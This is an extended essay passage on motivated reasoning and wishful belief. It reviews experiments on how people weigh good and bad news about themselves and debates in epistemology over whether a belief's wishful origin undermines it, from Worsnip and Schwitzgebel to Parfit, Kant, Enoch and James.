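A bias towards good news proves wishful thinking only if it disappears when people have nothing to wish for. Mobius and colleagues invited some of the students back a month later to estimate the rank of a robot from the same kind of reports. The students came much closer to Bayes' rule, as we should expect if they had been protecting their opinion of themselves. But only 78 students completed this part, and only 39 remained after the researchers excluded those who had revised an estimate in the wrong direction or had never revised one. The abstract of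 the final 2022 version of *Managing Self-Confidence* reports the same two biases and again describes both as substantially less pronounced when people's egos were not at stake.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective information about their intelligence and their beauty. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they responded erratically, paid too little attention to how strong it was and became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral comparison, the direction of the news made no difference. Mobius and colleagues found a slightly different bias, in which people simply gave bad news less weight, whereas here they seem to have handled it unpredictably. In both studies, the difference between responses to good and bad news depended on the news being about oneself.

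Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, looked for the same difference and did not find it. He asked 326 people at New York University about four events. The first was scoring in the top 15% on a quiz of math and English skills, the second was correctly estimating the temperature in New York on a random day, and the other two depended on rolls of virtual dice. A random 30% of participants judged another person's quiz score instead of their own. For each event, participants had a 50% chance of being eligible to win $80 if it had happened. They received three reports, each with a two-in-three chance of being right.

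| What people judged | Study | Weight on news that it was so | Weight on news that it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own IQ score in top half | Mobius and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Own quiz score in top 15% | Coutts | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Another person's quiz score in top 15% | Coutts | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Own temperature estimate correct | Coutts | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Easier dice event | Coutts | 0.48 | 0.82 |
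| Harder dice event | Coutts | 0.40 | 0.89 |

Coutts's participants gave more weight to bad news about themselves than to good news. But the imbalance was even larger when the news was about dice, which had no bearing on their self-esteem, and the chance of winning $80 made no difference. So the imbalance probably came from a general habit in handling evidence. If Coutts had tested only the quiz, comparing participants' judgments of themselves with their judgments of other people, he might have wrongly concluded that people are unduly harsh on themselves.

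Coutts suggests that the habit might be giving too little weight to whichever kind of report comes less often, as people tended to do in his study. His events were unlikely, so 63% of the reports were negative and people gave too little weight to the positive ones. He thinks this may help to explain why studies disagree. Mobius and colleagues and Eil and Rao, who found a bias towards good news, gave people about as much good news as bad. A 2011 study by Seda Ertac, in which good news was rarer, found a bias towards bad news. Two other studies that Coutts cites found no clear bias.

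This explanation casts more doubt on the bias towards bad news than on the bias towards good news. If people neglect the rarer kind of report, the effect should roughly average out when half of all reports are good, as in the IQ experiment. It also would not explain why students with two good and two bad reports became more confident. The bias that Mobius and colleagues found may therefore be real, but it was small, the evidence comes from one short test, and the comparison that links it to a wish involved very few people. As they acknowledge, their experiment was also too short to show whether people forget bad news sooner than good; this could happen even if people weigh bad news fairly at first.

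The kind of good news may matter too. A fall in deaths from childhood cancer would please almost anyone, but few people have much reason to convince themselves of it. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) argues that pleasantness alone is not enough to bias people. If that is right, Coutts's finding about the $80 prizes is a poor guide to what people do when their self-respect is at stake, and his quiz results are a better one.

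### The dispute over optimism about the future

Other researchers have studied whether people are biased about what will happen to them. In a 2011 study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, which Coutts describes, people estimated their chances of misfortunes such as getting Alzheimer's disease or being robbed, and then received information about them. They changed their estimates more when the news was good. Sharot and colleagues later wrote that humans in general "tend to discount bad news but embrace good news." In 2016, Punit Shah and colleagues criticized some of the evidence from such studies.

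The reasonable response is harder to identify in such a study than in one with Wise Bob and Joke Bob, because the news is usually about people in general. Suppose a woman thinks that the average household has a 30% chance of a burglary over some period, and that her own chance is 20% because her building has a guard. She then learns that the average is really 25%. An experimenter who compares this figure with her estimate for herself will count it as bad news and expect her to become more worried. But the average is lower than she had thought, so she may sensibly lower her own estimate to, say, 17%. The experimenter would then wrongly record a reasonable change as ignoring bad news, or even as moving in the wrong direction.

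The experimenter would need to know what she already believed about the average, and why she thought she differed from it, to classify the news properly. It is also hard to pay people for accuracy when the answer may not be known for decades. The laboratory experiments therefore give better evidence about whether a wish is influencing a belief, although the beliefs they test matter much less to people than the prospect of dementia.

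### From a group to one person

A well-designed experiment can show that a group of people treats good and bad news about themselves differently, but not good and bad news about a robot. This doesn't show that everyone in the group is biased. Jettinghoff found a self-serving bias among participants who approved of letting social and emotional goals guide their reasoning, but no sign of one among those who disapproved, so an average across all participants would not accurately describe either group.

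The average can also be precise when the individual figures are not. Mobius and colleagues calculated their weights from 612 students, who gave four estimates each. Each weight has a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of about 0.013. For a single student, the standard error would be roughly 25 times as large, or about 0.3, which is far more than the 0.07 difference between the weights on good and bad news. A student could show a much bigger difference by misreading one question or typing the wrong number.

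By the same rough estimate, detecting a bias of this size in one person would take several hundred reports, far more than the violinist will ever get from auditions. If she gave bad news only half the weight she gave good news, a dozen reports might be enough, but she would need to have written down her confidence before and after each one. She would also need to know how reliable each report was, and real panels have no known error rate. When she gives less weight to a low ranking than to a high one, she may be favoring herself, or she may have noticed that the panel that ranked her low was tired and had heard forty players that day.

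## Does a wishful origin make a belief unjustified?

We can rarely prove that a wish has influenced a particular person's belief. But suppose the violinist knows that she would not have come to believe she is good enough to win if she hadn't wanted to believe it. Whether she should give the belief up depends on what damage the wish has done. Ellis complains that philosophers have paid little attention to this question, although much of their interest in motivated reasoning comes from the idea that something is wrong with it.

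### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. If a rival tells the violinist that she only thinks she can win because she wants to, he may be right about why she believes it, but he hasn't given any reason to think she will lose.

Philosophers of science make a related distinction between how someone discovers an idea and how they justify it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, mention the example of a chemist who first sees the structure of benzene in a dream. The dream doesn't matter as long as he can defend the structure to his colleagues afterwards. Similarly, the violinist's wish may have given her the idea that she could win, but her rankings and recordings can show whether the idea is justified.

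But the chemist's colleagues can check his defense, and they don't necessarily share his hopes. The violinist mostly defends her belief to herself, so she still has the wish that gave her the idea when she judges the evidence for it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that even a community of experts would reliably catch bad arguments, because arguments can be hard to judge and the members may all be biased towards the same conclusions.

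A belief's origin also matters when the belief is used as evidence. Suppose the violinist's sister, who knows nothing about music, expects her to win only because the violinist sounds sure. If the sister learns that this confidence came from a wish, she no longer has a reason to expect a win, but she hasn't learned anything that suggests a loss. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater. The violinist would have one too if she relied on a recording as evidence that her rhythm is steady, then learned that the engineer corrects everybody's rhythm.

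Some explanations of a belief support it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. His memory is both part of the cause of the belief and a good reason for it. The violinist's wish is a cause of her belief but not a reason for it, and philosophers disagree about what follows from that.

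### Evidence, reliability and experience

Evidentialism is the view that justification depends on evidence. According to *Morality Justifies Motivated Reasoning*, the dominant view among philosophers is that a belief is justified only if it is proportionate to the evidence and based on it. A wish can interfere with either condition. If the violinist's rankings support 70% confidence and her wish raises it to 95%, her belief is out of proportion to the evidence. If she would be confident whatever her rankings were, her belief is not based on them, so an evidentialist can call it unjustified even if the rankings are good. An evidentialist has no objection to her wanting to win if she believes in her chances because of her rankings and only as far as they allow.

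According to reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends instead on how it was formed. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Good eyesight is reliable in this sense, but wishful thinking isn't, because wanting something to be true is a poor guide to whether it is.

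Goldman raised a difficulty for his own theory. In a world where a benevolent demon makes wishful beliefs come true, wishful thinking would be reliable, but it seems odd to call those beliefs justified. Goldman considered several replies, including that justification requires a process to be reliable in circumstances nobody has manipulated, and that it depends on whether we believe the process is reliable.

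The violinist could face a less fanciful version of this problem. Suppose she attends a school so selective that nine in ten of its graduates are good enough to win an orchestral seat. Graduates who believe they are good enough because they want to be will be right nine times in ten, without looking at any evidence. A reliabilist can reply that the relevant process is believing what one wants to be true about any subject, which is usually unreliable. But reliabilists then need a way to decide how broadly to describe a process, and whether the violinist's belief is justified depends on that choice.

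A wish might even affect what she hears, so that a recording of unsteady playing sounds steady to her. In *How is Wishful Seeing like Wishful Thinking?*, Siegel describes Frank, who wishfully believes that his best features are obvious to everyone today. This belief makes a passerby's neutral expression look approving to him. From his point of view, it is reasonable to conclude that the passerby approves. But it would be strange if he could gain evidence for his belief from an experience that the belief produced.

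Siegel argues that wishful thinking can make a belief ill-founded, that wishful seeing is possible, and that if a wish can make a belief ill-founded, it can do the same to an experience. Siegel calls the lack of support for the last premise a major gap and sets out to fill only part of it, by arguing that experiences can depend on desires in the same ways beliefs do. Someone could accept this and still hold that a wishful experience justifies belief as much as any other experience does.

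Peter Markie's example of two gold prospectors illustrates the disagreement. They look at the same nugget, and it looks like gold to both. The expert sees it that way because he has learned to recognize gold, and the novice because he wants to find some. Markie thinks it implausible that the novice is as justified as the expert. Michael Huemer holds that we have some justification for believing whatever seems true to us unless we have reason to doubt it. He replies that the novice is justified as long as the novice is unaware that his desire is affecting him, because it would be strange, from the novice's own point of view, to refuse to believe what seems plainly true.

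If the violinist didn't know about her wish's influence, Huemer would say she could trust what she hears, and Siegel might disagree. But we have supposed that she does know, so Huemer would agree that she has a reason for doubt, and the two views no longer differ much in her case.

### Good arguments found because of a wish

It can be reasonable to look for reasons after reaching a conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine someone who reads, in a study by an association of ice cream manufacturers, that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life expectancy. She assumes the study is flawed and then looks for the flaw. She has good grounds for expecting one, so Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't count this as rationalization. For them, a person rationalizes only if a factor such as self-interest, which isn't a good reason for the conclusion, both makes her favor it and biases her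 search for support.

The hardest case for any theory is one where the wish leads to good reasons. After a poor season, the violinist badly wants to think that she can win the next audition, so she reads the comment sheets from her last three auditions, which she had been too discouraged to open. All three panels put her near the top in the prepared pieces, and each time she lost her place in the sight-reading round. The next audition has no sight-reading. She now has a good argument that she can win, but she would not have read the sheets without the wish.

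Suppose the wish only made her open the drawer. She read every sheet, and would have admitted it if they had been discouraging. Her belief then seems as justified as anyone's. Siegel makes the same point about a researcher who investigates a hypothesis because she hopes it is true. If she comes to believe it because of strong evidence, her belief depends on her hope, but the hope has not made it ill-founded.

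Suppose instead that she would have accepted almost anything as support. If the sheets had been discouraging, she would have blamed the dry acoustics of the hall and felt just as sure. She happened to find a good argument, and she understands it. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, considers cases like this and finds it unclear whether the person is irrational. One could say that her evidence justifies the conclusion but that she doesn't believe it in a justified way. But on the standard account, that is true only if her belief isn't based on her good reasons, and it seems to be. The wish explains why she finds the argument convincing, but she still believes because of the argument. To call her irrational, we would have to deny that the argument is her real basis or reject the standard account.

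Turri holds in *Believing For a Reason* that we believe something for a reason when the reason causes the belief in a non-deviant way, not through some freak chain of causes. This doesn't settle the violinist's case. The comment sheets did cause her belief, but we can argue about whether the route was deviant, since her wish would have led her to accept any argument for it. Unlike Miss Improper, the juror in the earlier example who judged the facts by reading tea leaves, she sees how the missing round improves her chances.

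A teacher who gives every essay an A will give an excellent essay the mark it deserves, but without assessing it. Similarly, the violinist accepted a good argument without testing whether it was good. Her conclusion has the support it needs, and someone else could adopt her argument and be fully justified. But she couldn't have rejected the argument if it had been bad, at least on this subject. That seems to be a defect in how she believes, though not in the argument itself.

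This defect need not be permanent. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe "basis shifting," in which someone starts with a biased opinion, later finds fully satisfactory grounds for it, and comes to hold it on those grounds. They think philosophers who say this happened with their own views are sometimes right. We could test the violinist's belief by asking what would happen if the orchestra announced that it was adding a sight-reading round after all. If her confidence fell, it would have depended at least partly on the argument. If she had a new reason by the evening and felt as confident as before, her belief would still depend on the wish.

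She may instead have judged fairly what she read but read selectively, turning to the comments on her prepared pieces and skipping the pages on how she plays with others. Worsnip notes that Thomas Kelly sees no epistemic irrationality in believing what such one-sided evidence supports, because he regards the choice of what evidence to gather as a practical one. Worsnip and others think we can criticize this choice on epistemic grounds too. Bernhard Salow argues that nobody should be able to deliberately tilt her own evidence in favor of a belief, because knowing what she has done weakens the evidence. This fits the earlier example of repeated second opinions, where a favorable verdict meant less to someone who knew how the violinist had obtained it. If she remembers which pages she skipped, she can't treat the rest as a fair sample, but if she has forgotten, she may now be reasoning well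 from evidence she earlier gathered less honestly.

Old rationalizations can also supply the premises for new, sound reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's example is Dana, who gets a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill in her change and talks herself into keeping it. When she later sees a man keep extra change at a café, she infers that this is fine too, because the cases are alike. She has no stake in his change and her inference is good, but she wouldn't have drawn it without the earlier rationalization. Similarly, if the violinist wishfully decided years ago that her teacher was out of touch, she may now rely on that belief to discount his doubts about her, and examining only her current reasoning would not reveal the problem.

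### Imagining the opposite wish

People who suspect themselves of bias often ask, "Would I believe this if I wished otherwise?" Asking this may help the violinist who would have blamed the acoustics see how easily she would have dismissed the same evidence if she had disliked it. But it can also lead people to reject justified beliefs or keep unjustified ones.

A belief can be justified even if the person would not hold it without a wish. A violinist who wants to win an orchestra audition may read all her comment sheets fairly and conclude that she can, though she would not have opened them without that wish. Her ability could also have been different without it. If she had never wanted to play in an orchestra, she would not have practiced for years, and she would be right to think that she couldn't win.

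The opposite wish would bring its own bias. Suppose she hoped to be judged not good enough, because that would give her an excuse to stay near her family. She might then dwell on every criticism in the same sheets. Her two judgments would differ, but this alone would not show which was closer to the evidence. A better question is what she would think if she had no wish either way. Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose testing this by asking whether she would still regard her reasons as good enough if she did not have her preference. They also ask whether she would be just as confident if she had not had those reasons.

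The question can also fail to expose an unjustified belief. If she expects to win because of her horoscope, and would trust it even if she hoped to lose, her belief is unjustified for a reason unrelated to wishing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that even their two tests give only signs of rationalization. A habitual rationalizer may happen to find reasons so strong that she would have accepted them anyway, and a strongly motivated person may give up her conclusion if she can't find any plausible support for it.

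She also has to answer the question herself. If a wish made the comment sheets look better than they were, it can make her imagined impartial self agree with her too. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe how checking for bias could make matters worse. A person looks for bias in her reasoning, misses it because it is hidden from her, and becomes more confident because she has checked.

### Debunking arguments

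A debunking argument aims to show that a belief loses support once we know what caused it. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* cites the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who defends "process debunking," which means rejecting a belief as unjustified because a defective process such as wishful thinking produced it. This would work against the violinist only if she knew for certain how she had arrived at her belief, and people seldom do. Worsnip's argument needs only a suspicion. In his version:

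1. If a belief is suspiciously convenient, this is some evidence that it came from motivated reasoning.
2. Evidence that a belief came from motivated reasoning is some evidence that it is irrational.
3. Someone who gets evidence that her belief is irrational should become less confident in it.
4. So someone whose belief is suspiciously convenient should become less confident in it.

The support for step 1 is that motivated reasoning is common and leads to convenient beliefs, whereas fair reasoning leads to them only when the evidence supports them. Suppose the violinist thinks it equally likely that she reviews her own playing fairly and that she always judges in her own favor. If fair reviews are favorable half the time, one favorable review should raise the probability she assigns to bias from 50% to 67%. Three favorable reviews of unrelated questions, such as her tone, her rhythm and the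 fairness of the last panel, should raise it to 89%. Worsnip likewise stresses that a pattern of convenient beliefs is more suspicious than a single one.

Step 2 allows for exceptions. The violinist who found a good argument by luck may not be irrational. But she can't tell by introspection whether she was lucky, so learning that she reasoned from a wish still gives her some reason to worry.

White is skeptical of such arguments. He points out that he would not believe that the philosopher David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy. His education has no bearing on when Hume was born, but it would be silly for him to doubt the date for that reason. Worsnip agrees, and explains that studying philosophy doesn't suggest that White reasoned badly about the date, whereas a belief's convenience does suggest bad reasoning. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Vavova makes the related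 point that an influence is irrelevant only relative to a particular belief and a particular person.

Worsnip reports that White does find one case troubling, in which someone learns that her view on a moral question depends on a coin flip inside her head. White thinks she should lose confidence because it turns out she wasn't doing any moral reasoning. Worsnip changes the example so that the coin sets off reasoning instead. Heads leads her to the best arguments for one side, and tails to the best arguments for the other. This seems just as disturbing, although she now reasons throughout. In motivated reasoning, the wish determines which arguments a person reaches, as the coin does here. If the violinist would have found a convincing argument for whichever conclusion she wanted, finding this one convincing gives her little reason to trust it.

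Critics mostly attack step 3. They hold that the violinist's confidence should depend only on how well her evidence supports her belief. Eyal Tal, as Worsnip presents him, argues that evidence of one's own irrationality is never useful. If the violinist's belief is rational, such evidence is misleading, and if her belief is irrational, the evidence is superfluous because she should already have given the belief up. She knows that one of these must be true, so she should ignore the evidence of her irrationality.

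The same reasoning would justify ignoring a smoke alarm, since the alarm is misleading if there is no fire, and people already have a reason to leave if there is one. The alarm is still useful because they may not have noticed the fire. Worsnip makes a similar reply to Tal. Evidence of irrationality would be useless to a perfect reasoner, who would already have seen what her other evidence supports, but it is useful to people who may have missed it.

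Worsnip also argues that a rule that people should keep convenient beliefs when the evidence supports them would change very little, because wishful thinkers sincerely believe that the evidence supports theirs. Defenders of the rule can answer that it may be true even if people follow it badly. Worsnip responds that the truth of such rules depends partly on how well they serve our purposes, a claim he admits is controversial. The reply to Tal is the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on this claim.

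The critics are right that the violinist's wish is not evidence about her playing. According to Worsnip, Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures concede this, though they think evidence of bias can undercut a belief. They hold that evidence of bias affects whether a person believes in a justified way, not whether her evidence justifies the conclusion. Worsnip thinks they concede too much, but he leaves the defense of his own view for another paper.

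Debunking arguments also apply to the people who use them. The rival who says the violinist is fooling herself wants the same seat, so his belief is convenient too. Schwitzgebel and Ellis observe that being quick to see rationalization in others can itself be a rationalization for dismissing their views.

### How much confidence should remain

If the violinist accepts that a wish has probably influenced her, she still has to decide how confident to be. Jones (2002) discusses the claim that certain explanations of our own beliefs threaten those beliefs once we accept them. It would be hard for her to think "I can win, and the only reason I think so is that I want to" and go on believing she can win. But she rarely has to accept anything so extreme. Worsnip says only that she should become less confident, and notes that this need not mean giving up the belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical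 Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that such influences can matter in ways other than defeating a belief.

A simple model shows roughly how large the change is. Suppose the violinist starts out 50% confident that she is good enough, then reviews her comment sheets and recordings. A fair review gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not she is good enough. A biased review always comes out in her favor. The table shows how confident she should be afterwards.

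| Chance, before the review, that it would be biased | Her confidence after a favorable review | Her confidence after an unfavorable review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 68% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 75% | 54% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | Cannot happen |

If she suspects bias, her confidence should fall from 80% towards 50%, where she began, but never below it. If she is certain that her review was biased, she has learned nothing from it and should be as confident as she was before. If she had begun at 25%, because she knows that only one in four players with her training is good enough, a worthless review would leave her at 25%. That low figure would come from what she knows about other players, not from noticing her own wishful thinking. So she would be wrong to infer that she can't win from the fact that she wanted to think she could.

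In the model, the violinist has only the verdict of her review to go on, as if she were reading an instrument. But she also has the comment sheets, which she can reread. This helps more when the comments take less judgment to interpret. It takes little judgment to see that three panels ranked her second, so a wish can do little to distort her reading. Deciding whether a panel's remark about her "personal" phrasing was a compliment takes much more. Schwitzgebel and Ellis similarly expect less rationalization on questions with a formal solution than on those that depend on what seems plausible. The violinist should therefore discount her confidence most where it rests on her own impressions, and hardly at all where anyone could read off the answer.

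The right-hand column stays at 20% because a biased review would never have gone against her. An unfavorable result must have come from a fair review, so she should give it full weight. But she shouldn't give it extra weight for being painful, since a fair review is still wrong one time in five. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention philosophers whom Peter Singer convinced that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity. Presumably few wanted to be convinced, which suggests they weren't rationalizing, but they may still have been mistaken.

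Even this assumes that her wishes can bias her in only one direction. Some people expect the worst to avoid disappointment, and a violinist who is tired of auditions might be relieved to learn that she will never be good enough. If there is an even chance that her reviews always go against her for reasons like these, an unfavorable review should lower her confidence only to 40%.

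## Can the comfort a theory gives count in its favour?

The violinist's wish to win explained why she believed she could, but it gave her no reason to think so. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that needing a belief, or benefiting from it, can sometimes count in its favour. Theories of personal identity are a useful test case because they affect how people think about their own deaths.

A theory of personal identity explains what makes someone the same person at different times. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit defended reductionism, the view that a person's existence over time consists only in a brain, a body and a series of connected thoughts, memories and experiences, with no soul or other deep fact. In one of his thought experiments, each half of a man's brain goes into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. They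 can't both be him, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim. Yet his relation to each of them seems to contain everything that matters in ordinary survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is this psychological connection, which comes in degrees, and not identity.

Parfit said he found this view consoling. His life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and when he changed his mind the walls seemed to disappear. He felt closer to other people and less troubled by his death. He would no longer exist, but some later thoughts and memories would still be connected to his life.

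Comfort could be an effect of accepting reductionism, a motive for examining it or a reason to think it true. Parfit described comfort as an effect. Someone who lies awake worrying about death might read his book in the hope of relief, which would make comfort her motive. This does no harm if she then judges the arguments fairly, as with the violinist who opened her comment sheets because she wanted good news. But she may read about one theory after another and stop at the first consoling one. David Enoch (2007), in *An outline of an argument for robust metanormative realism*, remarks that philosophers often seem to care more about their conclusion than their argument, and would look for another argument if the first failed.

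It is hard to see how comfort could be a reason to think reductionism true. If believing it would calm someone equally whether it were true or false, their calm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave their confidence in it unchanged. Belief in an immortal soul also comforts many people, and it contradicts reductionism.

### Does denying a lasting self reduce the fear of death?

Buddhist philosophers also deny that a self persists through life, and they teach that people fear death because they mistakenly believe in such a self. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested whether people who deny a lasting self fear death less (*Death and the Self*, 2018). They compared Tibetan Buddhist monastics living in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi and Americans. They also asked 30 senior monastic scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist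 ought to.

The monastics clearly professed the doctrine. Participants rated how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Monastics averaged 6, Americans 79 and the other groups between 49 and 57. Every monastic answered 0 for five years ahead. Participants also said whether various thoughts reassured them about death, including the thought that no self stays the same over time. Nearly 1,600 people, 300 of them monastics, then filled in a questionnaire about what frightened them about dying in a year.

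| Group | Belief in an unchanging core self (1 to 7) | Reassured by the thought that no self lasts | Fear of self-annihilation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 |
| Christian Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 |
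| Scholars' answers for a good Buddhist | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 |

The monastics feared self-annihilation far more than any other group did, although this is the fear that the doctrine ought to relieve and almost all of them said the doctrine reassured them. Nichols and colleagues write in their abstract that the monastics showed greater fear of death in general. This overstates their results, because self-annihilation was only one of six kinds of fear on the questionnaire, and the monastics scored about the same as most other groups on all six combined.

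In another task, participants imagined that they and a stranger would both die in six months, and that they had one dose of medicine. They could take it and live another six months, or give it to the stranger, who would gain anywhere from a month or less to more than five years. Among the monastics, 72% kept the medicine however much longer the stranger would live. Only 34% of Hindus, 31% of nonreligious Americans and 26% of Christian Americans did so. Parfit had said that he became more concerned about other people when he changed his view, but the monastics showed no sign of this.

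The monastics believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so a lack of that belief doesn't explain their fear. Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics sincerely accept the doctrine but still feel that the past they remember and the future they imagine are their own. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate attachment to the self that only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. Parfit similarly thought he might never completely lose the feeling that there was something more to his identity, and compared this to being afraid at a high window while knowing that he was safe.

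The study shows that people can say a theory comforts them while remaining very afraid of the thing it should make less frightening. It doesn't show that the doctrine makes people more afraid, because people who already feared annihilation may have been more likely to enter a monastery. Parfit may have described his own feelings accurately, but his experience is weak evidence that other people would feel the same.

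Even if the monastics had been unusually calm, this would have been evidence only that belief in a lasting self contributes to the fear of death, not that the belief is false.

### Kant and the man in love

An older argument relies on need instead of comfort. In Immanuel Kant's *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), it runs roughly as follows:

1. Morality commands us to promote the highest good, in which people are virtuous and are as happy as they deserve to be.
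2. We can't seriously pursue an aim that we regard as impossible, so we must suppose that the highest good is possible.
3. We can't see how nature alone would match happiness to virtue. We can make sense of it only by supposing that a moral God arranged the world, and that we are free and immortal.
4. Theoretical reasoning can neither prove nor refute these suppositions.
5. So a person who accepts the moral command is justified in making them, for the purposes of moral action.

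Thomas Wizenmann, a young German philosopher, had objected to this way of arguing in an open letter to Kant. Walschots (2024), in *Thomas Wizenmann*, explains that Wizenmann's example was a lover who infers that his love is returned simply because he needs it to be. In Kant's retelling, the man instead has deluded himself with an idea of beauty that exists only in his head, and concludes that someone who matches it must really exist somewhere.

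Kant agreed with Wizenmann about every need that comes from inclination. The lover's need doesn't entitle him to his conclusion or give anyone else a reason to accept it. But Kant thought his own argument began from a need that comes from the moral law. Since that law binds every rational being, he argued, everyone may assume whatever makes it possible to obey.

This does separate the two cases, but a need that everyone shares can still go unmet. Kant's argument therefore depends on the claim that we cannot have a duty to do the impossible, and a critic can use this claim against him. If we have no independent reason to think that happiness will ever match virtue, perhaps our duty is only to bring the two as close together as we can, which requires neither God nor immortality.

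Kant didn't claim to have proved that God exists or that we are immortal, and he thought that even a good person's faith might sometimes waver. His argument doesn't support most wishful beliefs about oneself, since the violinist, for example, has no duty to win an orchestral seat. Immortality is a harder case because someone may think that morality requires her to assume a future life and also be terrified of death. She can't easily tell which sustains her belief.

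### What deliberation cannot do without

Enoch makes a more recent argument of this kind, and he claims that it provides epistemic justification. He asks whether there are objective truths about what we have reason to do, which we discover rather than create. According to a review of his 2011 book, *Taking Morality Seriously*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he starts from what it is like to deliberate. When the violinist asks herself whether to audition or accept a teaching job, she seems to be looking for the right answer. If she thought neither choice could be better than the other, she might as well toss a coin.

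*Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification* (McPherson and Plunkett, 2014) sets out Enoch's argument. A project is intrinsically indispensable if it would be irrational to give it up, and Enoch thinks deliberation is such a project. Something is instrumentally indispensable to a project if removing it would undermine our reasons for engaging in the project. Enoch concludes that if deliberation requires us to trust our sense that some choices really are better than others, that sense gives us some justification for believing that they are, though later evidence could defeat that justification.

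This can look like the lover's mistake again, because we might need such truths even if there are none. Enoch answers by comparing deliberation with explanation. Scientists believe in electrons because electrons are part of the best explanation of what they observe. A skeptic could call this wishful too, since it assumes that the world can be explained. If we may trust our best explanations because we can't rationally give up trying to understand the world, Enoch thinks we may also trust what we can't deliberate without. He adds that usefulness alone is not enough. Scientists need sleep to do research, but he doesn't count sleep as indispensable in his sense.

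Worsnip argues against this analogy in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*. One difference is that if electrons really do explain an observation, they must exist, whereas something we have to believe in to deliberate may not exist. For example, perhaps nobody can deliberate without assuming that several choices are open to her, even if only one is.

McPherson and Plunkett object that Enoch's kind of indispensability has too little to do with truth. They imagine Hallie, who has taken a drug that lets her believe anything at will. A tone-deaf demon sings to her and threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. She clearly ought to form the belief for moral reasons, but she has no epistemic justification for it. Enoch could reply that the belief is useful to Hallie but not something deliberation itself requires.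 The example can be changed so that the demon threatens to destroy her ability to deliberate instead. She then needs the belief to deliberate, but she still has no evidence about his singing. Enoch might reply that the belief, like sleep, is an outside condition that happens to keep her mind working. This would answer the example, but he would still have to explain why something deliberation itself requires is any better connected to the truth.

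Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to avoid the difficulty by arguing from what creatures like us need to inquire successfully. Successful inquiry is more closely connected to truth than successful choice is.

Even if Enoch's argument works, it doesn't justify believing something because it is comforting. The violinist can deliberate well while expecting to lose, and she can plan for her old age without deciding whether Parfit was right about the self.

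### Clifford against James

Clifford, who condemned the owner of the sound ship as well as the owner of the rotten one, held that it is always wrong for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The American philosopher and psychologist William James replied in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. He argued that our "passional nature", meaning our hopes, fears and other feelings, may decide what we believe when a choice meets four conditions:

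- It is live, meaning that the person could take either side seriously enough to act on it.
- It is forced, meaning that she can't avoid choosing.
- It is momentous, meaning that the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and she can't reverse the decision later.
- By its nature, evidence cannot decide it.

James distinguished two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, and objected that Clifford put avoiding errors first. A person who believes nothing will never be wrong but will miss every truth. He thought Clifford's advice also came from a feeling, the fear of being fooled. He accepted that scientists should usually wait for evidence, because they rarely face a forced choice. His main concern was religion, where he thought someone who waits for proof loses the benefits of faith as surely as someone who rejects it.

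The condition that a choice must be forced is hard to apply. Someone can remain undecided about reductionism all her life and still make a will and save for retirement, so the choice doesn't seem forced. It becomes forced if losing the comfort of a belief counts as choosing against it, as James suggests about religion. But by that standard almost any comforting belief would involve a forced choice, so the condition would rule out very little.

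The requirement that the evidence leave the question open can also be abused. Evidence that makes a claim 90% likely does not prove it, but it settles the question well enough for most purposes. Kunda's work suggests that people who want a particular conclusion are good at interpreting the evidence to allow it. A violinist with three low rankings might tell herself that nobody can really measure musical talent, so she is free to believe what she likes.

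James's argument is strongest when believing something helps to make it true, which is the subject of the next section. In other cases, it shows at most that a person is permitted to believe. If the evidence for and against immortality is evenly balanced, she may believe in it because she hopes it is true, but her hope is not further evidence for it.

### Pragmatism and the wrong kind of reason

Many philosophers think comfort is the wrong kind of reason for belief. If someone asks herself whether she will survive her death, the thought that survival would be comforting doesn't help her answer the question. It may give her a reason to do something that would make her believe it, such as visiting a hypnotist, but a reason to do that doesn't support the belief itself.

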